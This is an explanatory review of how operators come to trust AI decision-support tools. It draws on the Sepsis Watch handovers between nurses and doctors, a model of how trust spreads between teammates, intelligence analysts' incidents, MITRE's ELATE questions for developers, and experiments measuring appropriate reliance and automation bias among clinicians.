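Other differences could explain part of the gap. The nurses had extensive in-person training, while the doctors heard about the programme at meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop it, compared with one of the seven doctors. The nurses also enjoyed the investigative work, whereas for the doctors the programme mostly meant more phone calls. Interviews with 15 volunteers can't show which of these differences mattered most.

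### What the handover did

Doctors who received warnings by telephone were judging the nurses' decisions as well as the model. Nurses were uncomfortable assessing patients with little information in their records, so they sometimes waited for more before calling. If a doctor was resuscitating someone, the nurse might not get through for an hour or two. A doctor who never received a call could not tell whether the model had missed the patient or the nurse had not passed on the warning.

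Delays in passing on alerts could make a model seem much less accurate to doctors than it is. If a model detected 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, but nurses reached the doctor in time for only about three-quarters of those 80, the doctors would hear about only 60 in time. They might conclude that the model had missed 40 patients when it had missed 20. Faster calls from nurses would help, as would a more accurate model.

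The call had an advantage over an automatic alert. Doctors said they were more likely to ignore messages that popped up in the records system, while a person on the phone got their attention immediately. The nurses also read the records first, so they could filter out some warnings. But each call was still an interruption, and one doctor found it even less helpful when it contained no new information. The doctor then had to find the other staff caring for the patient and pass the message on.

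The nurses and doctors had not worked together before the programme began. Some doctors asked who was calling and whether they could be sued if they decided not to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. One nurse felt unable to urge a doctor to start antibiotics, because the doctors didn't know the nurses or understand their role. Another would not argue with a doctor who disagreed, because the doctor had seen the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. Deferring to the doctor made use of better information, but it also meant that a nurse's confidence in the model often had little influence on the decision.

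To make the calls easier, the nurses grouped patients together, avoided shift changes, asked whether it was a good time, and mentioned details from the records to show that they had done some work first. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls this "repair work" because the new system had disrupted relationships that the staff then had to mend. Nurses did most of it, and others often overlooked or undervalued it. A hospital that copied only the software would be leaving out this part of the system.

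Doctors sometimes asked the nurses why a patient was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't answer because Sepsis Watch doesn't explain its scores. A more transparent model might have made this part of the handover easier. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the developers give more weight to building relationships and respecting professional judgement than to making the model interpretable. The interviews partly support this view, since the calls improved as the two teams got used to each other. The interviews also show that good relations between the developers and each team were not enough, because the teams still had to get to know one another.

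Sandhu and colleagues report that even doctors who doubted a warning sometimes watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. A call from a colleague may therefore change what a doctor does without changing the doctor's opinion of the tool.

After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. The developers also gave nurses more space for written comments. A later study tested the model's predictions on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health, but did not test the arrangement between nurses and doctors.

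With a different sepsis system, used at two emergency departments run by the University of California San Diego, nurses receive the alert and decide whether to tell a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (2024) reports that nurses passed on about 55 per cent of alerts, and that the patients in those cases were more likely to get antibiotics on time. Deaths from sepsis also fell after the hospitals introduced the system. The nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway, so the difference in antibiotic timing doesn't prove that passing on alerts sped up treatment.

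San Diego's arrangement probably avoids some of Duke's difficulties because the alert goes to nurses who often open the patient's records as part of their work, not to a remote team. These nurses are more likely to have seen the patient and to know the doctor. Emergency doctors there may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and might not open the right record soon enough to see an alert themselves.

### The Trust Inference and Propagation model

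Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that reputation matters most when people lack direct experience. They also distinguish distrust, a negative belief, from an absence of trust, which may just mean that someone doesn't know what to think. A telescope operator who has never seen how MACHINA treats other sites may not know whether to trust it, so a colleague's opinion could have a large effect.

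Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, developed a mathematical account of this effect called the Trust Inference and Propagation model. It represents a person's trust in a machine with two running totals, α for favourable experience and β for unfavourable experience. Trust is the favourable share:

trust = α / (α + β)

When people use the machine themselves, its successes add to α and its failures add to β:

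- new α = old α + s × (share of the work that succeeded)
- new β = old β + f × (share of the work that failed)

The numbers s and f represent how strongly that person responds to success and failure. Someone who is quick to lose trust has a high f.

People also update their trust when they learn how much a teammate trusts the machine. Let t be the person's own trust in the machine, r the teammate's trust in it, and w the person's trust in the teammate. Then:

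- if r is higher than t, new α = old α + ŝ × w × (r − t)
- if r is lower than t, new β = old β + f̂ × w × (t − r)

Here ŝ and f̂ represent how strongly the person responds to good and bad reports. A teammate's report has more effect when it differs more from the person's own view of the machine and when the person trusts that teammate. If the two share the same view, the report has no effect.

For example, an operator in Maui starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so the operator's trust in the scheduler is 0.60. A colleague in Colorado trusts it at 0.90, and the Maui operator trusts the colleague at 0.80. If ŝ is 5, the colleague's report adds 5 × 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.60), or 1.2, to α. The operator's trust becomes 7.2 / 11.2, or about 0.64.

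If the operator trusted the colleague at only 0.20, trust in the scheduler would rise to 0.61. If the operator had ten times as much experience (α = 60, β = 40), trust in the scheduler would stay at about 0.60 even after hearing from the trusted colleague. In this model, hearsay influences people less as they gain experience, so a new site is the easiest to influence.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with the help of two drones. The model matched participants' trust ratings significantly better than one that considered only direct experience. This is good evidence that people's trust depended partly on their teammates, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the model also has more parameters to fit to each person than the simpler one.

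The model assumes that teammates report their trust honestly and that a single number can represent it. The second assumption is a problem for work across sites because conditions can differ. The operator in Colorado may trust the scheduler because skies there have been clear, while the operator in Maui has been working through cloud. Colorado's report of 0.90 could be well calibrated for its own conditions but still mislead the operator in Maui. A message that the scheduler "works well on clear nights" would be more useful than the number.

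The formula also counts a repeated opinion as new evidence. If the colleague in Colorado repeated the same view the next day, the Maui operator's trust would rise again, from 0.64 to 0.67, although neither had learned anything new about the scheduler. Real people may well behave like this, but operators who want calibrated trust would need to ask colleagues at other sites what they have seen since they last spoke.

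### Laboratory teams

A later experiment casts some doubt on the role the model gives to trust between teammates. In the experiment, 32 pairs of participants, some friends and some strangers, carried out a simulated search for threats with two drones of different reliability. Trust in the drones spread between teammates in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, so the model would predict more influence between them, but the difference in how far trust spread was not significant. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

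Communication delays could make common ground harder to maintain. Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions*, built a simulation in which astronauts, robots and ground controllers work together across Earth, the Moon and Mars. The researchers can change the communication delay and introduce disruptions. They report that resilient teams recovered faster, but recovery time is also one of their measures of resilience, so this doesn't explain what makes a team resilient. Researchers would learn more about trust if they used the simulation to compare teams that could see each other's plans with teams that couldn't.

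Most of this research concerns members of a single team. *Trust Contagion in Team of Teams (ToT) for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to how trust spreads between connected teams, such as those at Duke and in the telescope network.

One laboratory result resembles the conflict between Maui and Colorado. In a 2022 experiment, 22 teams of three, mostly students, carried out a reconnaissance mission in the computer game Minecraft from separate locations. Two members each controlled a robotic vehicle, and the third coordinated the mission. In the third of six phases, one vehicle broke down and the other had to go and help it. In 18 teams, the vehicle that broke down was the second operator's. Across all the teams, first operators' average rating of their own vehicle fell from 6.14 to 4.95 out of 7, even though most of their vehicles had worked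 properly. Second operators' average rating fell less, from 6.45 to 5.64. The researchers suggest that the detour may have made the helping vehicles seem less reliable. Ratings of the team as a whole hardly changed, so the helpers seem to have blamed the machine for the detour rather than their colleagues.

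## How colleagues and developers affect trust in a tool

Colleagues can change an operator's trust in a tool without giving an opinion of it. They may have helped design it, labelled its training data carelessly, or acted on its results without checking them. The best evidence comes from US intelligence work, where analysts use software to get through more data than they could examine themselves.

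### Thirty incidents from intelligence work

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, used the critical incident technique, in which people recount real events from their work. The 29 participants had collected, analysed or otherwise worked with intelligence in the US military and intelligence agencies. Each chose an AI tool they had used and described an event, or a series of events, that had made them gain or lose trust in it. One participant described two incidents, bringing the total to 30.

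Dorton and Harper then looked for factors that affected trust in each incident. Explainability and performance were the most prominent, and most incidents involved at least two factors. For example, one group of search-and-rescue planners had a mapping tool that produced bad results from bad data. Nobody in the group understood the theory behind the tool well enough to find the errors, so poor performance and poor explainability both affected trust.

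The planners' story comes from an early article on the study, Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* (2021). The article covers nine incidents from naval intelligence, and the table shows how many involved each factor.

| Factor | Trust gained (4 stories) | Trust lost (5 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, explanation or feedback | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
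| Reputation or endorsement | 2 | 0 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Some participants kept using an imperfect tool because they understood its faults. A collector of signals intelligence found that one tool was poor at classifying signals but good at pointing out ones a person could have missed, and used it for that. By contrast, a ship's captain who didn't know how a navigation tool produced its recommendations couldn't tell whether it was safe to override them.

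These analysts seem to have needed explanations more than the clinicians who used TREWS did. One likely reason is that clinicians can examine the patient themselves. An analyst who doubts a tool's report of a distant submarine usually can't go and look, so understanding the tool may be the only way to check the report.

However, the figures don't show that explainability matters most. In the naval article, Dorton and Harper combined understanding, explanation and feedback into one factor, which made it more likely to rank first. They also had no comparison group of incidents in which people trusted a tool that explained nothing. If most of the tools explained little, poor explanation would appear in nearly every account of lost trust, whether or not it caused the loss.

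### An impossible threat off Virginia

The naval article also describes an incident in which a tool damaged trust between the people who used it. An aircraft carrier's crew were completing their pre-deployment qualifications off the coast of Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer, who nearly called the crew to battle stations. The officer then realised that the threat could not be there, given the ship's location, the distance involved and other intelligence about where the threat was.

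The tool classified every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The watchstander didn't know about this setting, and the tool didn't explain its classification. If a signal had a 99 per cent chance of coming from an airliner and a 1 per cent chance of coming from an enemy bomber, the tool would label it a bomber. An operator who didn't know about the setting would think the tool had found a bomber, when the label meant only that a bomber was possible.

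The officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section. The watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls. The section took nearly half the deployment to win back the officer's trust by making correct reports and answering requests for information. Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat during that time.

A participant gave this account several years after the event, and the article does not include the officer's side. If the account is right, the officer blamed the whole section for a misunderstanding that a line of text on the screen might have prevented. It would have made more sense to doubt only the reports that depended on the tool's classification.

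### What a colleague's recommendation is worth

Two of the four naval stories about gaining trust involved a tool's reputation or a colleague's endorsement. One participant had some trust in a tool before using it because they trusted the team they were joining, which already used it. *You, Me, and the AI*, a paper on third parties in human-AI teams, proposes that people's trust in an AI teammate depends partly on how trustworthy a human teammate thinks it is and how that person behaves towards it. If so, watching a colleague use a tool could have the same effect as a recommendation, even if the colleague uses it only because a manager insists. Clinicians who used TREWS also relied on colleagues' recommendations, and F-16 pilots had videos of rescues.

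Both mentions of reputation in the nine naval stories came from the four about gaining trust, and none came from the five about losing it. This could easily be chance, since two mentions placed at random among the nine stories would both fall in those four one time in six. The method may also hide the effect of a bad reputation, because analysts whose colleagues warn them about a tool may never try it and so have no incident to recount.

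The 2018 interview study *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace* found that the people involved with a system featured more in distrust than in trust. They accounted for 29 per cent of participants' 87 statements about what leads to distrust and 12 per cent of the 134 about what leads to trust. Participation and transparency showed the opposite pattern, at 6 per cent for distrust and 17 per cent for trust. System quality was the largest category for both, at 57 per cent for distrust and 44 per cent for trust. These figures count statements, so a few talkative participants could have influenced them. The study was also not specifically about decision-support tools.

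### Who designed the tool and who labelled the data

Most research on trust in AI considers only the user, the tool and the setting. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) re-examined the 30 intelligence incidents for the influence of other people ("supradyadic" means involving more than a pair). Dorton looked for effects beyond endorsement and reputation, and found 27 cases.

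| When | What affected the participant's trust | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or experts took part in development | 10 |
| Before use | How people labelled or prepared the data | 7 |
| During use | Whether other people confirmed the tool's results | 4 |
| During use | Colleagues' inability to recognise errors | 2 |
| During use | Technical help close at hand | 1 |
| After use | How colleagues used the results | 2 |
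| After use | No way to give developers feedback | 1 |

Some of the 27 cases came from the same incident. Dorton doesn't report how many of the 30 incidents included at least one case, so the figures don't measure how common such effects are.

Participants tended to trust a tool more when they knew that users or experts in the work had helped develop it, and less when they knew that developers had left users out. One participant said of a tool's developers, "They knew the math behind it… they couldn't translate it for the [users]." Another had more trust in developers who were working with industry and younger users instead of doing what they had always done.

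MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), a list of questions for developers that quotes some of the same participants, describes what can go wrong without this help. One tool produced a map coloured red, yellow and green. Its users thought the map was correct but lost trust in the tool because they didn't know whether red was an order to stay away or just a warning to be alert. Another team built what a participant considered the best models of their kind, but real operations could never supply enough data to run them, and the programme was cancelled. Anyone who did the work every day could probably have pointed out both problems early.

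Operators who haven't yet seen a tool work can reasonably consider who helped design it when deciding whether to trust it. This evidence is indirect, because developers can ignore the users they consult or consult the wrong ones. Experts can also build their own habits, including bad ones, into a tool.

In seven other cases, trust depended on the people who had labelled or prepared the tool's data. The software learns from labels that identify what each training example shows, such as a truck or a missile launcher, so it also learns the labellers' mistakes. One participant complained that the labelling teams should have included senior people. In the same project, analysts had to label everything and could not answer "I don't know" or record how confident they were.

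Requiring analysts to label every image can add many errors to the data. Suppose an analyst feels confident about 70 images in 100 and labels 90 per cent of those correctly, but can only guess between two labels for the other 30. If the analyst has to label all 100, about 22 labels will be wrong, including seven confident mistakes and 15 bad guesses. Letting the analyst skip the doubtful images would lose the developers 30 examples but reduce the share of wrong labels from 22 to 10 per cent. Forced guesses also look the same as confident answers in the finished data, so nobody can remove them later. If the developers then use similar labels to test the tool, its measured accuracy will be unreliable too.

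One participant trusted a tool more because another person was verifying the data that went into it.

Staff can also spoil a tool's data after it comes into use. Vuori, Burkhard and Pitkäranta (2026), in *It's Amazing*, describe people in an organisation who manipulated, restricted or withheld the data an AI tool needed. The tool performed worse, which reduced trust further and stalled its adoption. A manager who saw only the poor results could easily blame the software.

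### Colleagues who check and colleagues who no longer can

In four cases, people who had reached their own conclusions without the tool confirmed its results during use. One participant asked another intelligence team about a threat that the tool had identified, and the team confirmed that the threat was in the area. Dorton expects contradiction to lower trust, but none of the incidents clearly shows this. In one case, outside analysts reported that a result must have been wrong, but it turned out to be right.

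Another team's agreement with a tool is strong evidence that the tool is right only if the team reached its answer independently. Suppose the tool and the team each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, both will be right on about 64 and both wrong on about four, so when they agree, they will be right about 94 per cent of the time. But if the team based its answer on the same faulty sensor, or had already seen the tool's result, its agreement would be much weaker evidence.

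Two participants lost trust in the tool because their colleagues could no longer recognise its errors. They said people had come to depend on the tool and no longer learned or kept up the knowledge needed to check it. One said, "The experts don't really have the same expertise."

Losing experienced staff who check a tool's reports can be a good reason to trust those reports less, even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose a tool makes ten mistakes in every 100 reports and experienced staff catch eight of them, so two get through. If their less skilled successors catch only three, seven get through, and anyone who uses the reports should rely on them less, even though a test of the software alone would find no difference.

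Human approval can reassure people for longer than it should. One of MITRE's examples is a targeting tool that users came to trust because a person had to approve each target it proposed. Their trust would be justified only while that person could still recognise a bad target.

One participant trusted a tool more because a technical expert across the hallway could quickly fix major failures. The expert made failures less disruptive, though no less likely. The same software could therefore deserve more trust at a headquarters with technical staff than on a ship without any, if it failed equally often in both places.

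### What happens to a tool's results

A tool can also lose an operator's trust because of what other people do with its results. One participant's team took a month or more to answer a question that an AI tool had already answered. When the team's figure differed from the tool's, people had already "latched on" to the tool's, and the team had to tell them that their bosses had been given the wrong answer. The team's estimate was a range, which people found less satisfying than the tool's output.

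The team couldn't have fully solved this problem by calculating faster, because a single figure can look more certain than a range even when it is less accurate. The managers would probably have been slower to commit if the tool had marked its figure as provisional and shown how much such figures usually changed later.

In another case, a participant couldn't tell whether a tool had missed something or a person had decided not to act on its alert. The emergency doctors who received Sepsis Watch alerts by telephone had the same difficulty. A record of each alert and what people did about it would let operators tell the software's mistakes from their colleagues' decisions.

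Another participant lost trust because they had no way to tell the developers about problems. They could only complain to colleagues in the same branch, who sympathised. This loss of trust may be reasonable even if the tool's current errors are tolerable, because developers can't correct errors they never hear about.

### Dorton's formula and his doubts about it

Dorton expresses the usual view of trust as a formula:

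T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

T is a user's trust in a tool in a particular environment, and each v is the level of one trust factor, such as reliability or ease of use. The letter f stands for whatever rule combines them. Dorton then adds other people's interactions with the tool, each represented by an h:

T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

For example, v₁ could be the tool's accuracy, h₁ how carefully people labelled its data, and h₂ whether another team had confirmed its latest result.

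The formula lists factors that affect trust, but it doesn't show how much each one counts or whether a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another, so it can't predict anyone's trust. Guo and colleagues' model covers much less, but it predicts how far a teammate's opinion will change someone's trust, which they could test. Dorton calls the new formula a "folk theory" and says it is probably still a gross oversimplification.

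Dorton also doubts whether all 27 cases belong in it. Some may not be about trust, and "fitness", or how well a tool suits the work, might describe them better. Bad data may also be a sign that the tool performs badly. If so, the formula would count the same problem twice, because performance is already one of the v factors.

This objection is strongest for the seven cases about data. It also applies, less strongly, to the four about confirmation, because another team's report is evidence of whether the tool was right. It is weaker for the expert across the hallway, who changed the consequences of a failure, and for the team whose managers acted on the wrong figure. In those two cases, a more accurate tool would have helped, but so would a change in how people used the same tool.

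To help settle the matter, researchers could give analysts identical software with the same record of accuracy and tell only some of them that junior staff had labelled its data. If those analysts trusted it less, the information would have affected their trust beyond what the tool's known performance could explain. They might still be thinking about performance, however, since careless labelling is a good reason to expect mistakes that don't yet appear in the record.

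### Submariners and other defence experts

Dorton and colleagues later extended the idea to a whole organisation in *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and should study it more in real working conditions. It presents work with submariners and proposes that trust depends on the people, the technology, the work and how these affect each other.

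Including the work among the influences on trust helps explain the incident off Virginia. A tool set to assume the worst every time may be useful in contested waters, where missing a real bomber could be fatal. During a training period near home, the same setting mostly creates false alarms. The tool can therefore become less trustworthy when the ship moves, even if the software and the watchstander stay the same. But this idea is so broad that almost anything in an organisation could count as an influence on trust, which makes it hard to find evidence against it.

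*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) questions whether the often "rationalistic" approaches defence organisations take to adopting AI are appropriate. Such approaches generally treat adoption as a decision made by weighing costs and benefits. The paper favours studying experts in the workplaces where they use AI.

The intelligence incidents give some support to this argument. One analyst trusted a tool because their new team already used it, a reason that a comparison of costs and benefits could easily overlook. Studying people at work would also capture events they leave out when they recount critical incidents, such as when an analyst checked a result with a colleague, found nothing wrong and forgot about it.

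### MITRE's questions for developers

Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, tried to make such incidents useful to developers. They thought that principles such as fairness and transparency were often too vague to tell a software team what to do. Their report for MITRE therefore starts with 67 incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI:

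- eight from new interviews with people in national security, aviation and healthcare
- 29 from earlier publications, including the intelligence studies
- 30 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

For each incident, they asked what had affected trust, what had contributed to it and whether the developers could have done anything about it. They then wrote questions that might have led the developers to prevent the problem or, where trust had grown, repeat the success.

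In one incident, a new display showed the software's conclusions but left out the raw data. Users were angry because they had relied on small cues in the data to notice things the software had missed, and the developers put the data back. Dorton and Stanley based a topic called "Raw Data Inspection" on this incident. It covers what raw data users might need to check the results, and how a display could show it only when they need it.

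They produced 101 topics in this way, then merged those that overlapped, which left 53 in eight areas.

| Area | Topics | Example of what developers should ask |
|---|---|---|
| User requirements | 6 | How do people make these decisions without AI? |
| Data, features and models | 8 | How will users learn about default settings? |
| Controls and safeguards | 10 | How could someone misuse the tool? |
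| Presenting results | 8 | Will users know what to do with a result? |
| Understanding the AI's behaviour | 4 | How will users notice that it has departed from its plan? |
| Collaboration | 4 | Could people in different roles see conflicting results? |
| Testing and handling errors | 5 | What do people need to know after something goes wrong? |
| Maintenance | 8 | How will users find out what an update has changed? |

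Dorton and Stanley suggest that the whole development team meet with some users and other people the tool affects for 30 to 60 minutes at the beginning or end of each short development cycle. They read the questions aloud, answer them with specific examples and write down how they will know whether they have dealt with each problem. The team should begin with user requirements, because these affect everything that follows, and return to earlier answers as the design changes.

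The carrier incident is one of the examples under "Bias Awareness". A team that had discussed that topic properly might have displayed the worst-case setting beside each classification, or trained new watchstanders to expect that setting.

The list is more useful for identifying problems than for ranking or solving them. Dorton and Stanley agreed on the topics through discussion, without coding the incidents independently, and they make no claims about which problems are most common or most harmful. They admit that developers could dismiss a difficult question as irrelevant or answer it superficially, and that the list gives no guidance on handling a serious problem.

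Dorton and Stanley think that removing 48 duplicates out of 101 suggests they had found most of the important topics. The duplicates are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the material overlapped from the start. The earlier publications included the intelligence study, Dorton's reanalysis of the same incidents, and the 12 sets of questions he had already written for developers. New incidents from a different kind of work would be a better test. If they produced few new topics, the list would probably be close to complete for that work too.

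Nobody has yet shown that teams who use the list build tools that operators trust appropriately. The meetings might even raise trust too much. Participants in the intelligence study trusted a tool more when they knew that users had helped develop it. Operators might therefore trust a tool more after hearing about the meetings, even if the developers changed nothing as a result.

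## Whether reported trust matches sound use

A factor that operators say builds their trust in a tool may not improve their decisions. It does so only if they act as their answers suggest, and if it increases their acceptance of the tool's good advice more than their acceptance of its bad advice.

### Why people's answers and actions differ

Rejecting advice often takes more work than accepting it, so busy people may follow advice they doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labelling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 pathology experts relied more on AI advice when they were short of time. But earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results, and in some, people relied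 on automation less.

People may also follow a tool they consider bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. People's ratings otherwise mostly matched their behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. A junior nurse who doubts an alert at 3 am may face a similar barrier if questioning it means waking a consultant.

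Operators can also override a tool they trust, so a single override is poor evidence of distrust. For example, a clinician may think a tool is good in general but wrong about a particular patient, and may be right about both.

People's accounts of their own decisions can be wrong too. In a 1998 flight-simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. All of them shut the engine down, although they insisted in an interview that they would only reduce its power to idle after such a warning. Many also remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. An interviewer relying only on these accounts would have concluded that the pilots check warnings against other instruments.

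### Two ratios for sound reliance

To measure whether people rely on a tool at the right times, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide once, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They then calculate two ratios from the cases in which the person and the tool disagreed:

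- Relative AI reliance: of the times a person was wrong at first and received correct advice, the share in which they switched to it.
- Relative self-reliance: of the times a person was right at first and received wrong advice, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Both ratios would be 1 for someone who always accepted the tool's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Suppose 100 nurses each decide whether a patient has an infection, see a tool's answer, and decide again.

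| First answer | Tool's advice | Nurses | Correct after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 84 |

Of the 20 nurses whose first answer was wrong, 15 switched to the AI's advice, so relative AI reliance is 0.75. Only four of the 10 who received wrong advice rejected it, so relative self-reliance is 0.40.

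These nurses would probably say they trusted the tool. It agreed with 70 of their first answers, which operators tend to take as a sign of accuracy, and it raised the number of correct decisions from 75 to 84. But six nurses gave up a correct answer because of it, so their patients would have been better off without it. The nurses' final decisions were also slightly less accurate than the tool alone, which was right 85 times. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the tool together do better than either alone, and this group narrowly misses that standard. If eight of the ten nurses who were right when the tool was wrong had kept their answers, 88 decisions would have been correct and the group would have met the standard.

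Counting only correct final answers would overstate how well the nurses used good advice. Of the 85 nurses whom the tool advised correctly, 80 (94 per cent) gave the right answer after seeing the advice, but 65 of those 80 had already given it before the tool advised them.

The ratios don't show whether a tool does more good than harm, because that also depends on how often it corrects people and how often it misleads them. On another ward, the tool might give correct advice to eight nurses who were wrong and wrong advice to 20 who were right. With the same ratios, six nurses would switch to the right answer and 12 would abandon it.

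The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the tool make the same mistake, which can harm patients just as much. Asking people for their own answer first changes the work being studied, because it is one of the remedies for accepting advice without checking it. People in these experiments may therefore resist wrong advice better than they would in their normal work.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI adviser that was wrong half the time. Participants switched to its correct advice 30 per cent of the time without explanations and 39 per cent of the time with them, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Their resistance to wrong advice did not change significantly. They rated their trust in the adviser almost identically, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them,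 so measuring trust alone would have missed the possible improvement in how they used its advice.

Few such experiments have tested real operators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices.

### Dermatologists who resisted too much

One of the exceptions is *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), an online study that ran from June to September 2023. In it, 223 German dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate and had it give wrong advice on five of the 24 images.

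The dermatologists showed the opposite pattern to the invented nurses. They resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86 per cent) but switched to correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 (10 per cent). Their accuracy rose from 64 to 65 per cent, but it would have been 79 per cent if they had followed the AI every time.

Some of this resistance may come from the scoring. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything between 41 and 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after seeing a correct warning therefore counted as not having switched, although in a clinic that doubt might have led to a biopsy.

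Dermatologists who trusted the AI more switched to its correct advice more often, but also resisted its wrong advice less often. If trust has this effect, a factor that only raises trust will lead operators to accept more correct advice and more wrong advice. Whether that helps depends on how they already respond to the advice. These dermatologists had far more to gain from correct advice than to lose from wrong advice, so more trust would probably have improved their decisions. More trust would have been riskier for the nurses, who already accepted most of the wrong advice.

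However, trust explained only about 6 per cent of the differences in how far dermatologists moved towards the advice. For the two ratios, the paper reports 24 and 21 per cent, but its test statistics imply about 6 and 4 per cent. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so following the advice may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to follow the advice.

### Half the wrong recommendations accepted

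*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) reports an online experiment that measured trust and acceptance for each piece of advice. The participants were 59 nurses and nine doctors, recruited in August and September 2025. Each read 21 short descriptions of invented patients, with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was right.

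| | Correct recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 568 (84%) | 374 (50%) |
| Rejected | 86 (13%) | 350 (47%) |
| No answer recorded | 26 (4%) | 24 (3%) |
| Total | 680 | 748 |

The researchers counted missing answers as rejections, so they report that participants rejected 112 correct recommendations, or 16 per cent. All the missing answers came from the half of participants who had a 45-second limit.

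Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjusting for other differences. Participants therefore had some sense of the advice's quality before learning whether it was right, and their decisions moved in the same direction as their trust. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though the AI had been making mistakes since the fifth case and they lost points for each wrong recommendation they accepted.

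The study doesn't show that individuals accepted advice they distrusted. The averages would be the same if some participants recognised an error and rejected the advice while others found it convincing and accepted it. The trust rating also partly overlapped with the decision, because one of its three questions was how likely participants were to act on the advice, and they answered it after choosing whether to accept. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for a first diagnosis, so the two ratios can't be calculated, nor can the number of participants who gave up a correct opinion. Most participants were nurses, who don't usually make such diagnoses alone and may have had no firm opinion to give up.

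Participants' general trust in AI at the start of the study did not clearly predict how much they trusted particular recommendations, after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the wish to use AI at work. Asking operators about AI in general may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will treat a particular alert.

### Automation bias among trained operators

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It can lead operators to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the tool gave no warning. The gap between trust and sound use would matter less in professional work if training or experience removed this bias.

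Training did not remove automation bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors whose recommendations were all sound scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

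Automation bias may not explain the whole difference. The first group had good advice on all six cases and the second on only three, so the second group would probably have scored lower even if its doctors had ignored every error. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the bias without removing it.

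Experience reduces the harm from wrong advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in the system, which probably made the radiologists less watchful, as months of good performance might in a hospital.

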